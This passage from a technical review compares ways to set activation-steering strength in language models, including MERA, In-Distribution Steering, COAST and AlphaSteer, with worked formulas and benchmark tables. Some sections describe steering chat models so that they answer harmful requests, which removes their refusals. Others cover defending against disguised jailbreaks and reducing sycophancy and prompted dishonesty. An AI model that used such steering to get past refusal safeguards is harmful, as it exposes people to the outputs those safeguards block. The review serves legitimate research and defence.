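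It would be convenient if the user didn't have to choose ε or any other limit. In the discrepancy principle, the noise level does this job. The obvious candidate in steering is the error in a test score. A model that answers 70% of 2,000 questions correctly has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000) = 0.010

or about one percentage point. One could then steer as strongly as possible while the loss in accuracy stays within one standard error, since a smaller loss is hard to tell from chance.

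This rule runs into trouble when the test gets bigger. Suppose that steering at a relative strength η causes a loss of 20η² percentage points, the quadratic part of the curve fitted to Yu and colleagues' results for the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B. The third column below gives the strength the rule allows. The last column gives the strength allowed if the user instead tolerates a loss of 3 points and requires the loss plus two standard errors to stay below that limit.

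| Questions | Standard error (points) | η if the loss may equal the standard error | η with a tolerated loss of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.05 | 0.32 | none |
| 2,000 | 1.02 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 8,000 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 200,000 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.37 |

If the standard error sets the limit on damage, a larger test always leads to weaker steering, and the strength goes to zero as the number of questions grows. The user already knew that zero strength does no damage. A standard error measures how precisely someone has tested the model, so it can't determine how much loss is acceptable.

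Comparing the steered and unsteered models on the same questions doesn't make the noise level a suitable limit. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is usually smaller than with separate sets of questions, because only questions whose correctness changes contribute to it. If 4% of 2,000 results change, it is at most about 0.45 percentage points. But stronger steering changes more results, which increases the error. The limit would then allow a larger drop in accuracy when it should be restricting the steering.

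Noise is better used to determine how much margin the user must leave below a tolerated loss. Testing on more questions reduces the margin and allows stronger steering, up to η = 0.39, where the true loss is 3 points. With only 500 questions, two standard errors already exceed the tolerated loss, so no strength can pass the test.

Some researchers do state a tolerated loss. Zhu and Zhu choose the strength with the largest effect among those that keep at least 80% of the unsteered model's ability score. For a model that gets 60% right, this allows a loss of 12 points, but they use only 50 examples, so the standard error is about 7 points. For one of their tests, Luo and colleagues fix a tolerated drop of 0.10 in advance and require the lower end of a 99% confidence interval to rule out a larger drop. Medical researchers use the same approach, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a new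 treatment isn't much worse than an old one.

### Does a small divergence on neutral text protect hard tasks?

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether a divergence limit on neutral text preserves abilities such as mathematics. There is good reason to doubt it, because the matrix F depends on the hidden state. A vector that barely affects the model's predictions in text about the weather may strongly affect its predictions in a proof.

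Luo and colleagues found a side effect of this kind. They tested their vectors against sycophancy on 64 facts, at the strengths already matched on neutral text. Each prompt had two versions, one in which the user was wrong about the fact and one in which the user was right. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, steering made the model favour the correct answer more when the user was wrong. But in three of them it also lowered the correct answer's score when the user was right, as if the vector made the model disagree with users whether or not they were right. In one case, the number of prompts on which Qwen preferred the correct continuation fell from 22 of 64 to 7.

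Despite the damage to the scores, human raters found no drop in how often either model's written answers gave the correct fact when the user was right. The damage may have been too small to change the text, or 64 facts may have been too few to reveal a drop.

Suppose the limit did hold on the hard task itself. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in any outcome's probability to at most √(KL/2). For a question that the model answers with a single token, a divergence of 0.001 nats changes the chance of a correct answer by at most 2.2 percentage points, and 0.1 nats by at most 22. In a longer answer, the divergences of the tokens add up. Over 500 tokens, 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.5 nats, and the probability of a correct solution could change by up to 50 percentage points. At 0.1 nats per token, the total is 50 nats and the inequality gives no useful bound.

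These are worst cases. Azizi and colleagues' reasoning models wrote thousands of tokens under a nominal budget of 0.001, and their accuracy held up. But we know this from tests on mathematics, and we couldn't have inferred it from the budget alone.

The inequality also assumes that the model draws its tokens at random. Many users instead have it always pick the most probable token, and then a tiny divergence can change which token it picks. If steering changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the divergence is only 0.0008 nats, but the model now always writes the other token, which in a calculation could be a wrong digit.

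The average divergence can be small even when steering greatly changes the prediction at one token. If steering causes no divergence at 99 tokens and 10 nats at the hundredth, the average is 0.1 nats. A user who cares about a hard task should measure the divergence on examples of that task and look at the largest values as well as the mean. They should also run the task at the chosen strength, with enough questions to detect the smallest loss in performance they consider unacceptable.

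## Should the strength vary between prompts and tokens?

A single strength moves every hidden state the same distance, although some need to move far and others don't need to move at all. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, a strength that transformed one answer had no obvious effect on another.

Varying the strength between prompts could reduce the total damage. Suppose three prompts need their readout raised by 0, 1 and 3, and that damage equals the square of the push. A constant push of 3, which is enough for all three prompts, does 9 units of damage to each, or 27 in total. Leaving the first prompt alone reduces the total to 18, and giving each prompt only the push it needs reduces it to 10. Steering less often and fitting the strength to the input are therefore two separate ways to reduce damage. Most published rules combine them, which makes it hard to tell which one works.

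### Steering until the predicted error is low enough

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, developed a rule called MERA to make models answer more questions correctly. At every layer they fit a readout w that predicts the model's error from the hidden state, where the error is one minus the probability of the right answer. They then look for the shortest change δ that brings the predicted error down to a threshold θ:

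minimise ‖δ‖² subject to w·(h + δ) ≤ θ

This is Morozov's form with a different target, and the solution is again a multiple of the readout, δ = αw. If w·h is already at or below θ, the best α is zero. Otherwise the shortest push stops exactly at the threshold, where w·h + α‖w‖² = θ, and therefore

α = (θ − w·h) / ‖w‖²

With ‖w‖² = 4, a predicted error of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.3, α is −0.1. The sign is negative because w points towards error. The push has length 0.2 and lowers the predicted error by 0.4.

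The paper also prints a compact version of this formula, in which α is the larger of zero and (θ − w·h)/‖w‖². This reverses the rule, because it gives α = 0 in the example but α = 0.05 for a state with a predicted error of only 0.1, which raises that error to 0.3. A correct implementation of MERA takes the smaller of the two numbers.

The formula replaces the choice of α with the choice of a threshold θ, and the readout's prediction can differ from the model's real error. Hedström and colleagues therefore try ten thresholds on labelled examples that they didn't use for fitting. They keep the threshold that improves accuracy the most, provided the gain exceeds a margin b. If no threshold passes, they don't steer at all.

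The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For N independent values between 0 and 1, the chance that their average is off by more than b is at most 2exp(−2Nb²). With K thresholds, the chance that any of the K averages is off by that much is at most K times as large. Setting this equal to an accepted risk r gives

b = √( log(2K/r) / 2N )

For ten thresholds, 1,000 examples and a risk of 1%, b is √(7.6/2,000), or 6.2 percentage points. With 250 examples it is 12.3.

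This margin is too small in one respect and too large in another. Steering can change the score on a single question by −1, 0 or 1, a range twice as wide as the formula assumes, so the inequality should require a gain of 12.3 points with 1,000 examples. But Hoeffding's inequality also allows for the most variable data possible. If steering changes the correctness of 10% of the answers, the standard error of the gain is at most one point, and a test that used this could accept much smaller gains. Hedström and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold on one part of the examples and confirming it on the rest. This doesn't help with Hoeffding's inequality, because confirming one threshold on 500 examples requires a gain of 7.3 points even with the formula's original range.

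They tested MERA on six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and five tasks, such as spam detection and MMLU questions, with two ways of reading off the answer, which gives 60 results. They score a gain in accuracy as a share of the possible gain, so going from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5. They score a loss as a share of the original accuracy. A mean-difference vector with a fixed strength raised accuracy in 18 cases and lowered it in 25. The same vector under MERA's rule raised it in 15 cases, lowered it in none and left it unchanged in 45. With the fitted readouts, MERA raised accuracy in 24 cases, by as much as 0.87 of the possible gain, left it unchanged in 34 and lowered it in two, with a loss of 0.01 each.

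Most of this safety comes from not steering. The comparison also favours MERA because the fixed-strength version added an untuned vector at a single layer, while MERA intervened at every layer. Hedström and colleagues didn't measure fluency or unrelated abilities, and they warn that steering may impair both.

### Staying among familiar hidden states

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, limit the strength by where the push ends up. For each layer they collect the hidden states of prompts on which the model shows the wanted behaviour without help. They reduce these states to a few principal directions and measure how far any other state lies from the group with the Mahalanobis distance d, which counts distance in standard deviations along each direction. The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of the group lies. The rule is

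choose the largest α for which d(h + αv) ≤ ε

Because d² is quadratic in α, the answer is the larger root of a quadratic equation, which is quick to compute for every token.

Suppose v has length one, ε = 2.45, and the group is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 along v and 1 across it. A state 10 units behind the centre gets α = 10 + 2 × 2.45 = 14.9. If the state is also 2 units to one side, that offset counts toward the limit and α falls to 12.8. If it is 3 units to the side, no strength satisfies the limit. The rule then uses α = 10, which brings the state as close to the centre as possible but still leaves it outside the familiar region.

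A state already at the centre still gets a push of 4.9, because the rule's target is always the far edge. So In-Distribution Steering varies the strength but still steers inputs that need no steering. It skips only layers where the steering vector separates the two groups of prompts poorly.

The team compared it with fixed strengths and with MERA on six chat models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table reports the same measure, the share of possible gain, averaged over the models. Seven tasks needed a one-token answer, and three needed written answers, which GPT-4.1 judged.

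| Rule | Gain, one-token answers | Gain, written answers | Perplexity, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.38 | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| MERA | 0.32 | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 4.3 |

MERA did badly in writing because it sometimes made the text incoherent. On a set of harmful requests, text from Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 27.5 with MERA and 5.4 with In-Distribution Steering, and one MERA-steered answer from a Gemma model was little more than the word "here" repeated. However, Vogels and colleagues had calibrated MERA's threshold on spam messages and kept it for everything else. This is good evidence that a threshold doesn't carry over from one task to another, but MERA's own procedure would have recalibrated it for each task and might have left the model unsteered.

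In-Distribution Steering may have outperformed fixed strengths simply because it steered more. On Gemma 2 2B, its average strength over all layers and tokens was 0.12 to 0.33, compared with 0.08 for a fixed strength of 1. The two averages were closest on the harmful requests (0.12 and 0.08), and there the gains were nearly the same (0.92 and 0.93). Across all six models, the fixed strength of 1 also had the lower perplexity on those requests. Vogels and colleagues tested no fixed strength above 1.5, so we don't know how much of the remaining gap a higher fixed strength would have closed.

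### Neutral text on the wrong side of the line

A rule that steers only some tokens needs a way to recognise them, and it can fail there. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. They trained a classifier on hidden states from good and bad answers. It provides a direction v̂ of length one and a boundary m, and they steer a token only if its projection ρ = h·v̂ is below m. They compare two strengths for these tokens:

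target projection: move ρ to μ + ασ
mirror projection: add 2α(m − ρ) to ρ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the good answers' projections. With α = 1, the second rule reflects the token across the boundary.

The chosen settings went much further than that. For honesty, the best α was 4 for mirror projection and 36 for target projection, which puts every steered token 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer. These are standard deviations of whole-answer averages, which vary less than single tokens. The table shows the judge's trait scores out of 100 and MMLU accuracy, which was 82.2% without steering.

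| Method | Honesty | MMLU, honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU, compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | – | 25 | – |
| Fixed strength | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Target projection | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Mirror projection | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

Under honesty steering, mirror projection stayed within about three points of the unsteered accuracy, while target projection lost 16 points, a larger loss than from steering every token with a fixed strength. Herbster and colleagues traced the loss to neutral tokens. Text such as an exam question is neither honest nor dishonest, but on Llama its hidden states fall near or below the honesty boundary, so the rule treats the text as dishonest.

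This mistake has very different effects under the two formulas. Suppose m = 0, μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, so that the target is 20. A clearly dishonest token at −2 moves by 22 under target projection and by 16 under mirror projection. A neutral token at −0.1 moves by 20.1 under target projection but only 0.8 under mirror projection. Mirror projection makes the push proportional to the distance from the boundary, which limits the harm from classification errors near it. However, honesty steering with target projection caused no such loss of ability on Qwen3.6 27B.

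Mirror projection also restored less honesty, closing 55% of the gap between the malicious and the ordinary prompt, compared with 77% for target projection. Some of its better MMLU score probably comes from weaker steering. The compassion results are more convincing, because mirror projection closed 82% of the gap with almost no loss, while a fixed strength closed 95% and lost about seven points.

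### Gates that know what neutral text looks like

The classifier in that experiment never saw neutral text. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* adds it to the training data. At each layer, a classifier learns to tell 32 toxic sentences from 32 neutral ones and then gives every token a probability g of being toxic. Additive steering becomes

h ← h + gαv

so a token that looks neutral barely moves. The gate works with any steering method, which allows a fair comparison of the same vector with and without it. The researchers tried values of α from 0 to 10 for each method and kept the one with the least toxicity among those that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The table gives the toxicity in percent.

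| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Mean difference | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Mean difference with the gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |

The gate reduced toxicity on all three models, and also did so when used with two other steering methods. MERA was no better overall than a mean difference with a well-chosen constant strength. MERA wasn't designed to reduce toxicity, but this result suggests that it beat fixed strengths by a wide margin in its own tests largely because nobody had tuned them.

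CAST, a cruder gate that either steers an input or leaves it alone, was less dependable. It reduced toxicity to 11.5% and 11.1% on the two Qwen models but only to 14.1% on Gemma, where constant steering reduced it to 4.5%. A gate that misses toxic inputs can do worse than constant steering.

Neutral examples can't cover every kind of text a model will meet. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* therefore separates two questions that a single classifier mixes up: whether a state already looks like the wanted behaviour, and whether it resembles the training examples at all. The strength depends on the cosine between the hidden state and the mean difference:

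s = 1 / (1 + exp(2κ cos))

With κ = 5, a cosine of −0.2 gives s = 0.88 and a cosine of 0.2 gives s = 0.12. A second gate then compares the prompt with a reference set of relevant prompts and weakens or stops the steering if the prompt is unusual. An exam question on the dishonest side would get a high s, but the second gate could still stop the steering.

### Steering only at the start

Steering can also be limited to a few tokens chosen by position, which requires no classifier. Zhu and Zhu steer only the last prompt token, or that token and the next four. Steering this briefly can have a lasting effect because later tokens attend to the altered state and each generated token becomes part of the context. For example, a reply that begins with "Sorry" usually continues as a refusal.

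Refusal is an easy case for early steering because the opening of a response largely decides the rest. In a harder test on four models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, early steering could often control the format of the final answer after a long mathematical solution. Prompting worked well when the requested format was the usual box around the answer, but steering worked better than prompting at getting the models to write the answer in plain text.

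To see how strength can make up for duration, Zhu and Zhu compare steering with strength λ at many positions and with strength β at one position j. If the push doesn't change how much attention each position receives, the two have the same effect on an attention head when

β = λ × (total attention on the steered positions) / (attention on position j)

If λ = 0.1 and 128 positions receive equal attention, the single push needs a strength of 12.8. If the chosen position receives ten times as much attention as each of the others, a strength of 1.37 is enough. In a test on 100 examples, the strength given by this formula matched continuous steering more closely than the others tried. But a push that matches continuous steering may also do as much damage, so Zhu and Zhu chose the strengths in their main experiments by a sweep.

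Experiments on OLMo 3 7B also compared steering only the first few tokens with using a constant strength, a strength that fades linearly or exponentially, and two adaptive rules. One rule was Dynamic Activation Composition. The other sets the strength to 12(1 − p), where p is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the wanted concept is already present. Steering one token generally preserved the most ability, and steering five gave more control. Several of the longer schedules gave still more control, but none was consistently better at both control and preserving ability.

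This comparison is weaker because Zhu and Zhu tested strengths of only 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of the hidden state. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the useful range for continuous steering was about 0.33 to 0.67, which falls between the tested values of 0.1 and 1. A constant strength of 0.5 might have come closer to matching the short prefixes, whereas a single token can probably tolerate a push that would ruin the text if repeated at every token.

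Starting to steer at the last prompt token can also be too late. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the generated tokens, honesty reached 38 to 42, compared with 62 to 77 when they steered the whole prompt as well. Their prompts included the instruction to lie, and steering apparently had to weaken it while the model processed the prompt.

### A budget spread over time

Diffusion language models start from masked or scrambled text and refine all positions together over many steps, which makes it easier to study when a property of the text appears. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) found that in one such model, half of the signal for topic had appeared after 2% of the steps, but half of the signal for sentiment only after 23%.

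Let s be the gain in the behaviour per unit of strength at step t, and let c measure how quickly damage grows there. If damage is quadratic, the best schedule solves

minimise ½ Σ c_t α_t² subject to Σ s_t α_t ≥ E

where E is the wanted total effect. At the optimum, a little more strength must buy the same effect per unit of damage at every step, which means that α_t is proportional to s_t/c_t. Take two steps with gains of 3 and 1, equal costs of 1 and a wanted effect of 4. Constant steering uses α = 1 at both and does 1 unit of damage. The best schedule uses 1.2 and 0.4 and does 0.8. If the gains are 4 and 0, it skips the second step and halves the damage.

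Because s and c can't be observed directly, Zhou and colleagues replace their ratio with the growth of relevant sparse-autoencoder features. They measure this growth in blocks of steps and divide it by its largest value, so the weight never exceeds 1. At the same overall α, their schedule therefore always steers less in total than constant steering, so it is unsurprising that it matched or beat constant steering on quality in 97.5% of those comparisons.

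Comparisons at equal effect are more informative. When the schedule and constant steering produced the same level of the behaviour, the schedule gave better text in 82% of cases. On MDLM, one of the two models with 124 million parameters, the best settings for single behaviours reached a classifier confidence of about 89% with both methods, but perplexity was 60 for the schedule and 86 for constant steering. When the two methods were matched on text quality, however, the schedule produced more of the behaviour in only 47% of cases. If the schedule improved the whole trade-off between behaviour and quality, it should have done better in that comparison too.

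The schedule did make α easier to choose. Using one value of α for all seven combinations of behaviours, instead of tuning it for each, lowered confidence by an average of 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points with the schedule, depending on the model, and by 1.4 to 9.2 points with constant steering.

### Better strength, or less steering?

Of the experiments here, only the diffusion one separates the benefit of steering only at important steps from the benefit of varying the strength. Zhou and colleagues included an on/off version that steers at full strength during the important steps and not at all outside them. At equal effect, it gave better text than constant steering in 67% of cases, and the schedule with varying strength beat the on/off version in 72%. Both benefits seem to be real, but these win rates don't show how large they are.

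For ordinary language models, the evidence for steering less often is stronger than the evidence for varying the strength. The toxicity gate helped every method on every model under the same limits on damage, and most of MERA's protection came from abstaining. In-Distribution Steering comes closest to varying only the strength, but it also steered more, so it is hard to tell how much of its advantage came from its strength rule. The exam questions do give one good reason to vary the strength as well, because a proportional push does little harm when the gate is slightly wrong.

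None of this removes the need to choose numbers.

| Rule | Settings that remain | Chosen by a search |
|---|---|---|
| Constant strength | layer, strength | both |
| MERA | threshold, accepted risk, minimum gain, penalty for fitting the readouts | threshold, for each task |
| In-Distribution Steering | distance limit, share of variance kept, cutoff for layers | none for each task |
| Target or mirror projection | layer, α, which tokens to consider | all three |
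| Toxicity gate | overall strength, number of principal directions, cutoff for layers | overall strength |
| Short prefix | layer, strength, number of tokens | layer and strength |
| Diffusion schedule | layers, number of features, number of blocks, overall strength | overall strength |

Four of the six adaptive rules have fewer settings to search than constant steering, though for the toxicity gate and the diffusion schedule this is partly because the researchers had already fixed the layers. It matters more whether a setting carries over to new tasks and models. MERA's threshold did not carry over, and the best layers for projection-based steering were about a third of the way through Llama but halfway through Qwen. In-Distribution Steering used the same three settings for all models and tasks, which is the strongest practical argument for it. Its principal directions kept 40% of the variance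 throughout, but in tests on Gemma 2 2B the best results came from keeping 30% to 42%, so a user with a very different model should check that number before relying on it.

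## Does it help to change what the penalty measures?

Plain Tikhonov regularization penalizes all steering vectors of the same length equally, even though some directions damage the model more than others. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a vector made of sparse-autoencoder features reduced a Llama model's accuracy far more than a mean-difference vector of the same relative length. A penalty that weighted harmful directions more heavily would change the steering vector itself, and might allow stronger steering before the text deteriorates.

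### The cheapest way to make a push

General Tikhonov regularization replaces the squared length δᵀδ with a weighted version, δᵀΣδ. The matrix Σ determines how large the penalty is in each direction. With Σ = diag(4, 1), the penalty for changing the first entry of the hidden state is four times the penalty for changing the second by the same amount.

Suppose the user wants a push of size c along a direction d of length one, at the lowest price:

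minimise δᵀΣδ subject to d·δ = c

At the minimum, no change that keeps d·δ fixed can lower the cost, so the gradient of the cost, 2Σδ, must be a multiple of d. This makes δ a multiple of Σ⁻¹d, and the constraint determines which one:

δ = cΣ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d), at a cost of c² / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

For d = (0.6, 0.8), ordinary steering uses δ = cd, which has a penalty of (4 × 0.36 + 0.64)c² = 2.08c². The formula gives Σ⁻¹d = (0.15, 0.8) and dᵀΣ⁻¹d = 0.73, so the change with the smallest penalty is c(0.21, 1.10), with a penalty of 1.37c². It is slightly longer than cd but changes the heavily penalized first entry less. Because the penalty grows with c², a fixed limit on the penalty allows a push 23% larger.

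The weighting doesn't choose the strength, however. With a readout w, a wanted change b and a penalty weight λ, the solution becomes

δ = bΣ⁻¹w / (wᵀΣ⁻¹w + λ)

The steering direction is the same for every λ, and λ still sets how far to steer. The benefit depends entirely on how accurately Σ reflects the harm of moving in each direction. If Σ is inaccurate, the formula shifts the push into directions that have a low penalty but damage the model.

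### COAST

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, use a penalty of this kind in a method called COAST. They define collateral damage as the average squared change along all the other features f that the model represents, which equals δᵀΣδ if Σ is the average of ffᵀ. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so they instead average hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of ordinary web text, with every activation h rescaled to length one. The penalty is therefore larger for changes along directions in which activations on ordinary text often have large components.

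COAST also keeps the hidden state's length fixed. For h and d of length one, it looks for a new state x:

minimise (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h) subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and d·x = γ

Here γ is the target cosine between the steered state and d. If the penalty were the same in all directions, the solution would be to rotate h directly towards d until the cosine reaches γ, a method called Slerp. When the penalty differs between directions, COAST starts from the Slerp solution and improves it by gradient descent within the constraints.

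In the experiments it takes only one such step. Nguyen and colleagues scale Σ so that its largest eigenvalue is 1 and use a step size of 0.3. Ignoring the correction for the constraints, the step undoes 60% of the movement along the most heavily penalized direction, but only 0.6% along a direction with a hundredth of that penalty weight.

The tests of COAST steered four chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer harmful requests. Damage was the loss of accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. On Gemma 2 9B, vector addition that succeeded on 30% to 40% of requests lowered accuracy by 10% to 20%, and the rotation method from *Angular Steering* succeeded on fewer than 10% of requests. At the same success rate, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with vector addition. COAST's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of Angular Steering.

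The weighting contributes very little to these gains, as the comparison with Slerp shows. The figures are averages over all steering strengths, in percent.

| Model | Success, Slerp | Success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |

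On average, weighting adds 0.5 points of success and 0.1 points of accuracy. More of COAST's advantage over vector addition probably comes from the way it scales γ, which it shares with Slerp. Both methods multiply γ by the size of each token's original cosine with d, so a token that has little to do with refusal hardly moves, whereas vector addition pushes every token equally far. This scaling also keeps the target cosine from exceeding the original in size, so the experiments tested removing or reversing a direction but not strengthening it.

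Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether their damage measure predicts lost accuracy. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the correlation was below −0.9 on each of the six benchmarks. But the test compares different steering strengths, and stronger steering raises the measure while lowering accuracy. The plain length of the steering vector would probably correlate strongly too, so this result doesn't show that Σ penalizes each direction by the right amount.

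The user still has to choose γ, the text used to compute Σ, the step size and the number of steps. COAST slows text generation by 1% to 4%.

### AlphaSteer

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, use a similar matrix to protect ordinary prompts. They want a model to refuse harmful requests that attackers have disguised, without changing its answers to harmless ones. Instead of a fixed vector, they add the output of a linear map Δ:

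h ← h + αΔh

If Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary prompts, the average squared length of Δh on those prompts is the trace of ΔΣΔᵀ. AlphaSteer makes this nearly zero by restricting Δ to act only on the part of h that lies along the eigenvectors of Σ with the smallest eigenvalues, which is very small for ordinary prompts. Within this restriction, it uses ridge regression to fit Δ so that Δh is close to a refusal vector r for harmful prompts.

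AlphaSteer restricts which parts of the hidden state its map can use as input, but it doesn't restrict the direction of the vector the map adds. Suppose ordinary prompts have the hidden state (5, 0.1), harmful ones have (5, 2), and the refusal vector is r = (1, 0). A map that multiplies the second entry by 0.5 and adds the result to the first gives harmful prompts the full refusal vector and ordinary prompts 5% of it. The map still adds this vector along the first entry, which is the one ordinary prompts use most. AlphaSteer therefore controls how much of the vector each prompt receives, but doesn't find a direction that does less damage.

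It works well as a gate. Sheng and colleagues measured the share of disguised attacks that each model resisted. They also measured a utility score, which averages compliance with safe questions, answer quality and accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Attacks resisted: unsteered, fixed vector, AlphaSteer | Utility: unsteered, fixed vector, AlphaSteer |
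|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48, 100, 92 | 67.1, 29.1, 67.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21, 100, 97 | 77.6, 19.7, 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25, 99, 98 | 63.8, 2.4, 62.4 |

No utility measure fell by more than 2.8 points. As Sheng and colleagues raised the strength, the models resisted more attacks while utility stayed level, so the exact strength hardly matters for ordinary prompts.

This protection doesn't cover the prompts that AlphaSteer steers. A refusal can be a short stock sentence, so damage to the model's other abilities hardly shows in it. Someone who steers towards honesty or a writing style needs good text from the steered prompts. The user must also choose α, the ridge constant β, the layers and the share of directions that count as barely used.

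A penalty can also protect against overfitting when the user learns the steering vector from a few examples. In *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) learned vectors of 4,096 entries from ten examples of tasks such as translation. They penalised the sum of the entries' absolute values, which sets many entries to zero, and added a term that can switch off whole attention heads. With both penalty weights at 0.01, Llama 3 8B translated 80% of words from English to French exactly as in the reference, compared with 50% without a penalty. For synonyms, the score rose only from 31% to 35%. Here the penalty is used in the classical way, to suppress noise in the data, and users could reasonably choose its weight by testing on held-out examples. But these scores don't measure damage to the model's other abilities.

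### Should the length stay fixed?

*Angular Steering* favours rotation because modern models normalize the hidden state before each block of computation, which leaves only its direction. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* tested whether keeping the length fixed protects the model. It steered seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters using two methods. Both gave every token's hidden state the same cosine γ with the steering vector, but one then restored the state's original length, while the other let it grow as ordinary addition does.

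At high γ, restoring the length led to much higher perplexity and lower MMLU accuracy. Another experiment kept the direction fixed and changed only the length. At γ = 0.7, setting the state to 1.2 times its original length, rather than exactly that length, cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. The effect on the steered behaviour stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all lengths tested.

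The reason may be geometric. Suppose h has length one and is at right angles to d. To reach a cosine of 0.7 without the state growing, its original content must shrink to √(1 − 0.49) = 71% of its size. Addition reaches the same cosine with that content intact, but makes the state 1.4 times as long. The study offers a similar explanation, that a state of fixed length has less room for the context when the steered concept takes up more of it.

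The distance from h to the steered state is 0.76 if the length stays fixed and 0.98 with addition. A penalty on plain distance is therefore lower for the fixed-length change, even though that change does more damage.

Letting the state grow may not always help. When all tokens received the same strength, restoring the length afterwards made almost no difference. The study gives no rule for choosing the length and tested no factor above 1.2. Fixing the length may also do less harm in COAST, which changes the normalized copies that each block reads rather than the hidden state itself.

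### Moving the steered state back

The penalties so far measure the change δ. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, instead correct the hidden state that results from it. They trained a diffusion model, the meta-model, on a billion hidden states from web text. It learns what ordinary hidden states look like by learning to remove noise from them. After steering, they mix the hidden state with an equal share of random noise, then use the meta-model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides details of the steered state, and the meta-model replaces them with plausible ones.

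This correction improved the trade-off between concept and fluency for 500 sparse-autoencoder features on Llama 3.1 8B and for three personality traits on its chat version. Across the three traits, it produced more of the trait at equal fluency. With a vector for an evil persona, for example, a strength of 3 with the correction gave the same fluency as a strength of 2 without it, but the fluency grade was only 34 out of 100, so both texts were poor.

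The correction itself does some damage. Passing unsteered hidden states through the meta-model raised the base model's loss by 0.05 and the chat version's by 0.09. The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average hidden state, which is stronger than most users want to steer. The user also has to set the share of noise, and more noise corrects more but keeps less of the steered state. For the 8B model, the meta-model has 3.4 billion parameters and covers only one layer.

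### Does covariance set the right price?

COAST gains slightly from weighting by the variation in hidden states, but Sadeghi and Becker found that directions adjusted for covariance often steered much worse than the mean difference. Their formula, (Σ + βI)⁻¹Δμ, is the cheapest push along the mean difference when the price matrix is Σ + βI. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | COAST | Sadeghi and Becker |
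|---|---|---|
| Matrix | average of hhᵀ on ordinary web text | covariance within each group of concept texts |
| Held constant | cosine with the mean difference, length of the state | KL divergence on neutral text |
| Adjustment | one gradient step | full formula, at many values of β |
| Measured | answers to harmful requests, benchmark accuracy | probabilities of prepared answers or words |

Differences in the amount of adjustment may explain much of the conflict. A single gradient step has roughly the effect of a large ridge constant β, which makes the weighting mild. COAST's step size corresponds to a β of about 1.7 times the largest eigenvalue of Σ. If that eigenvalue were a tenth of the sum of all 4,096, β would be nearly 700 times the average eigenvalue. Sadeghi and Becker's best directions used a β of 10 to 316 times the average variance, and the poor ones used a β close to that average.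 Both results are therefore consistent with mild weighting being harmless or slightly useful and strong weighting being harmful.

Strong weighting can turn the vector far from its original direction. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that Σ⁻¹d has the same direction as d only if d is an eigenvector of Σ. Otherwise the theorem guarantees only that their cosine is at least the smallest eigenvalue divided by the largest. If the largest eigenvalue is 1,000 times the smallest, that guaranteed minimum is 0.001. The new direction may still detect the concept well, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also found.

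Sadeghi and Becker's results also show how much the adjustment increases divergence under a constraint like COAST's. With their best detectors, a vector would have to be 2.2 to 4 times as long as the mean difference to make the same push along it, but could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long at equal divergence. By the square law, the full push would therefore cause roughly two to ten times the divergence of the mean difference. The covariance formula picks these directions because they should disturb the predictions less, so covariance within the groups is a poor guide to that disturbance.

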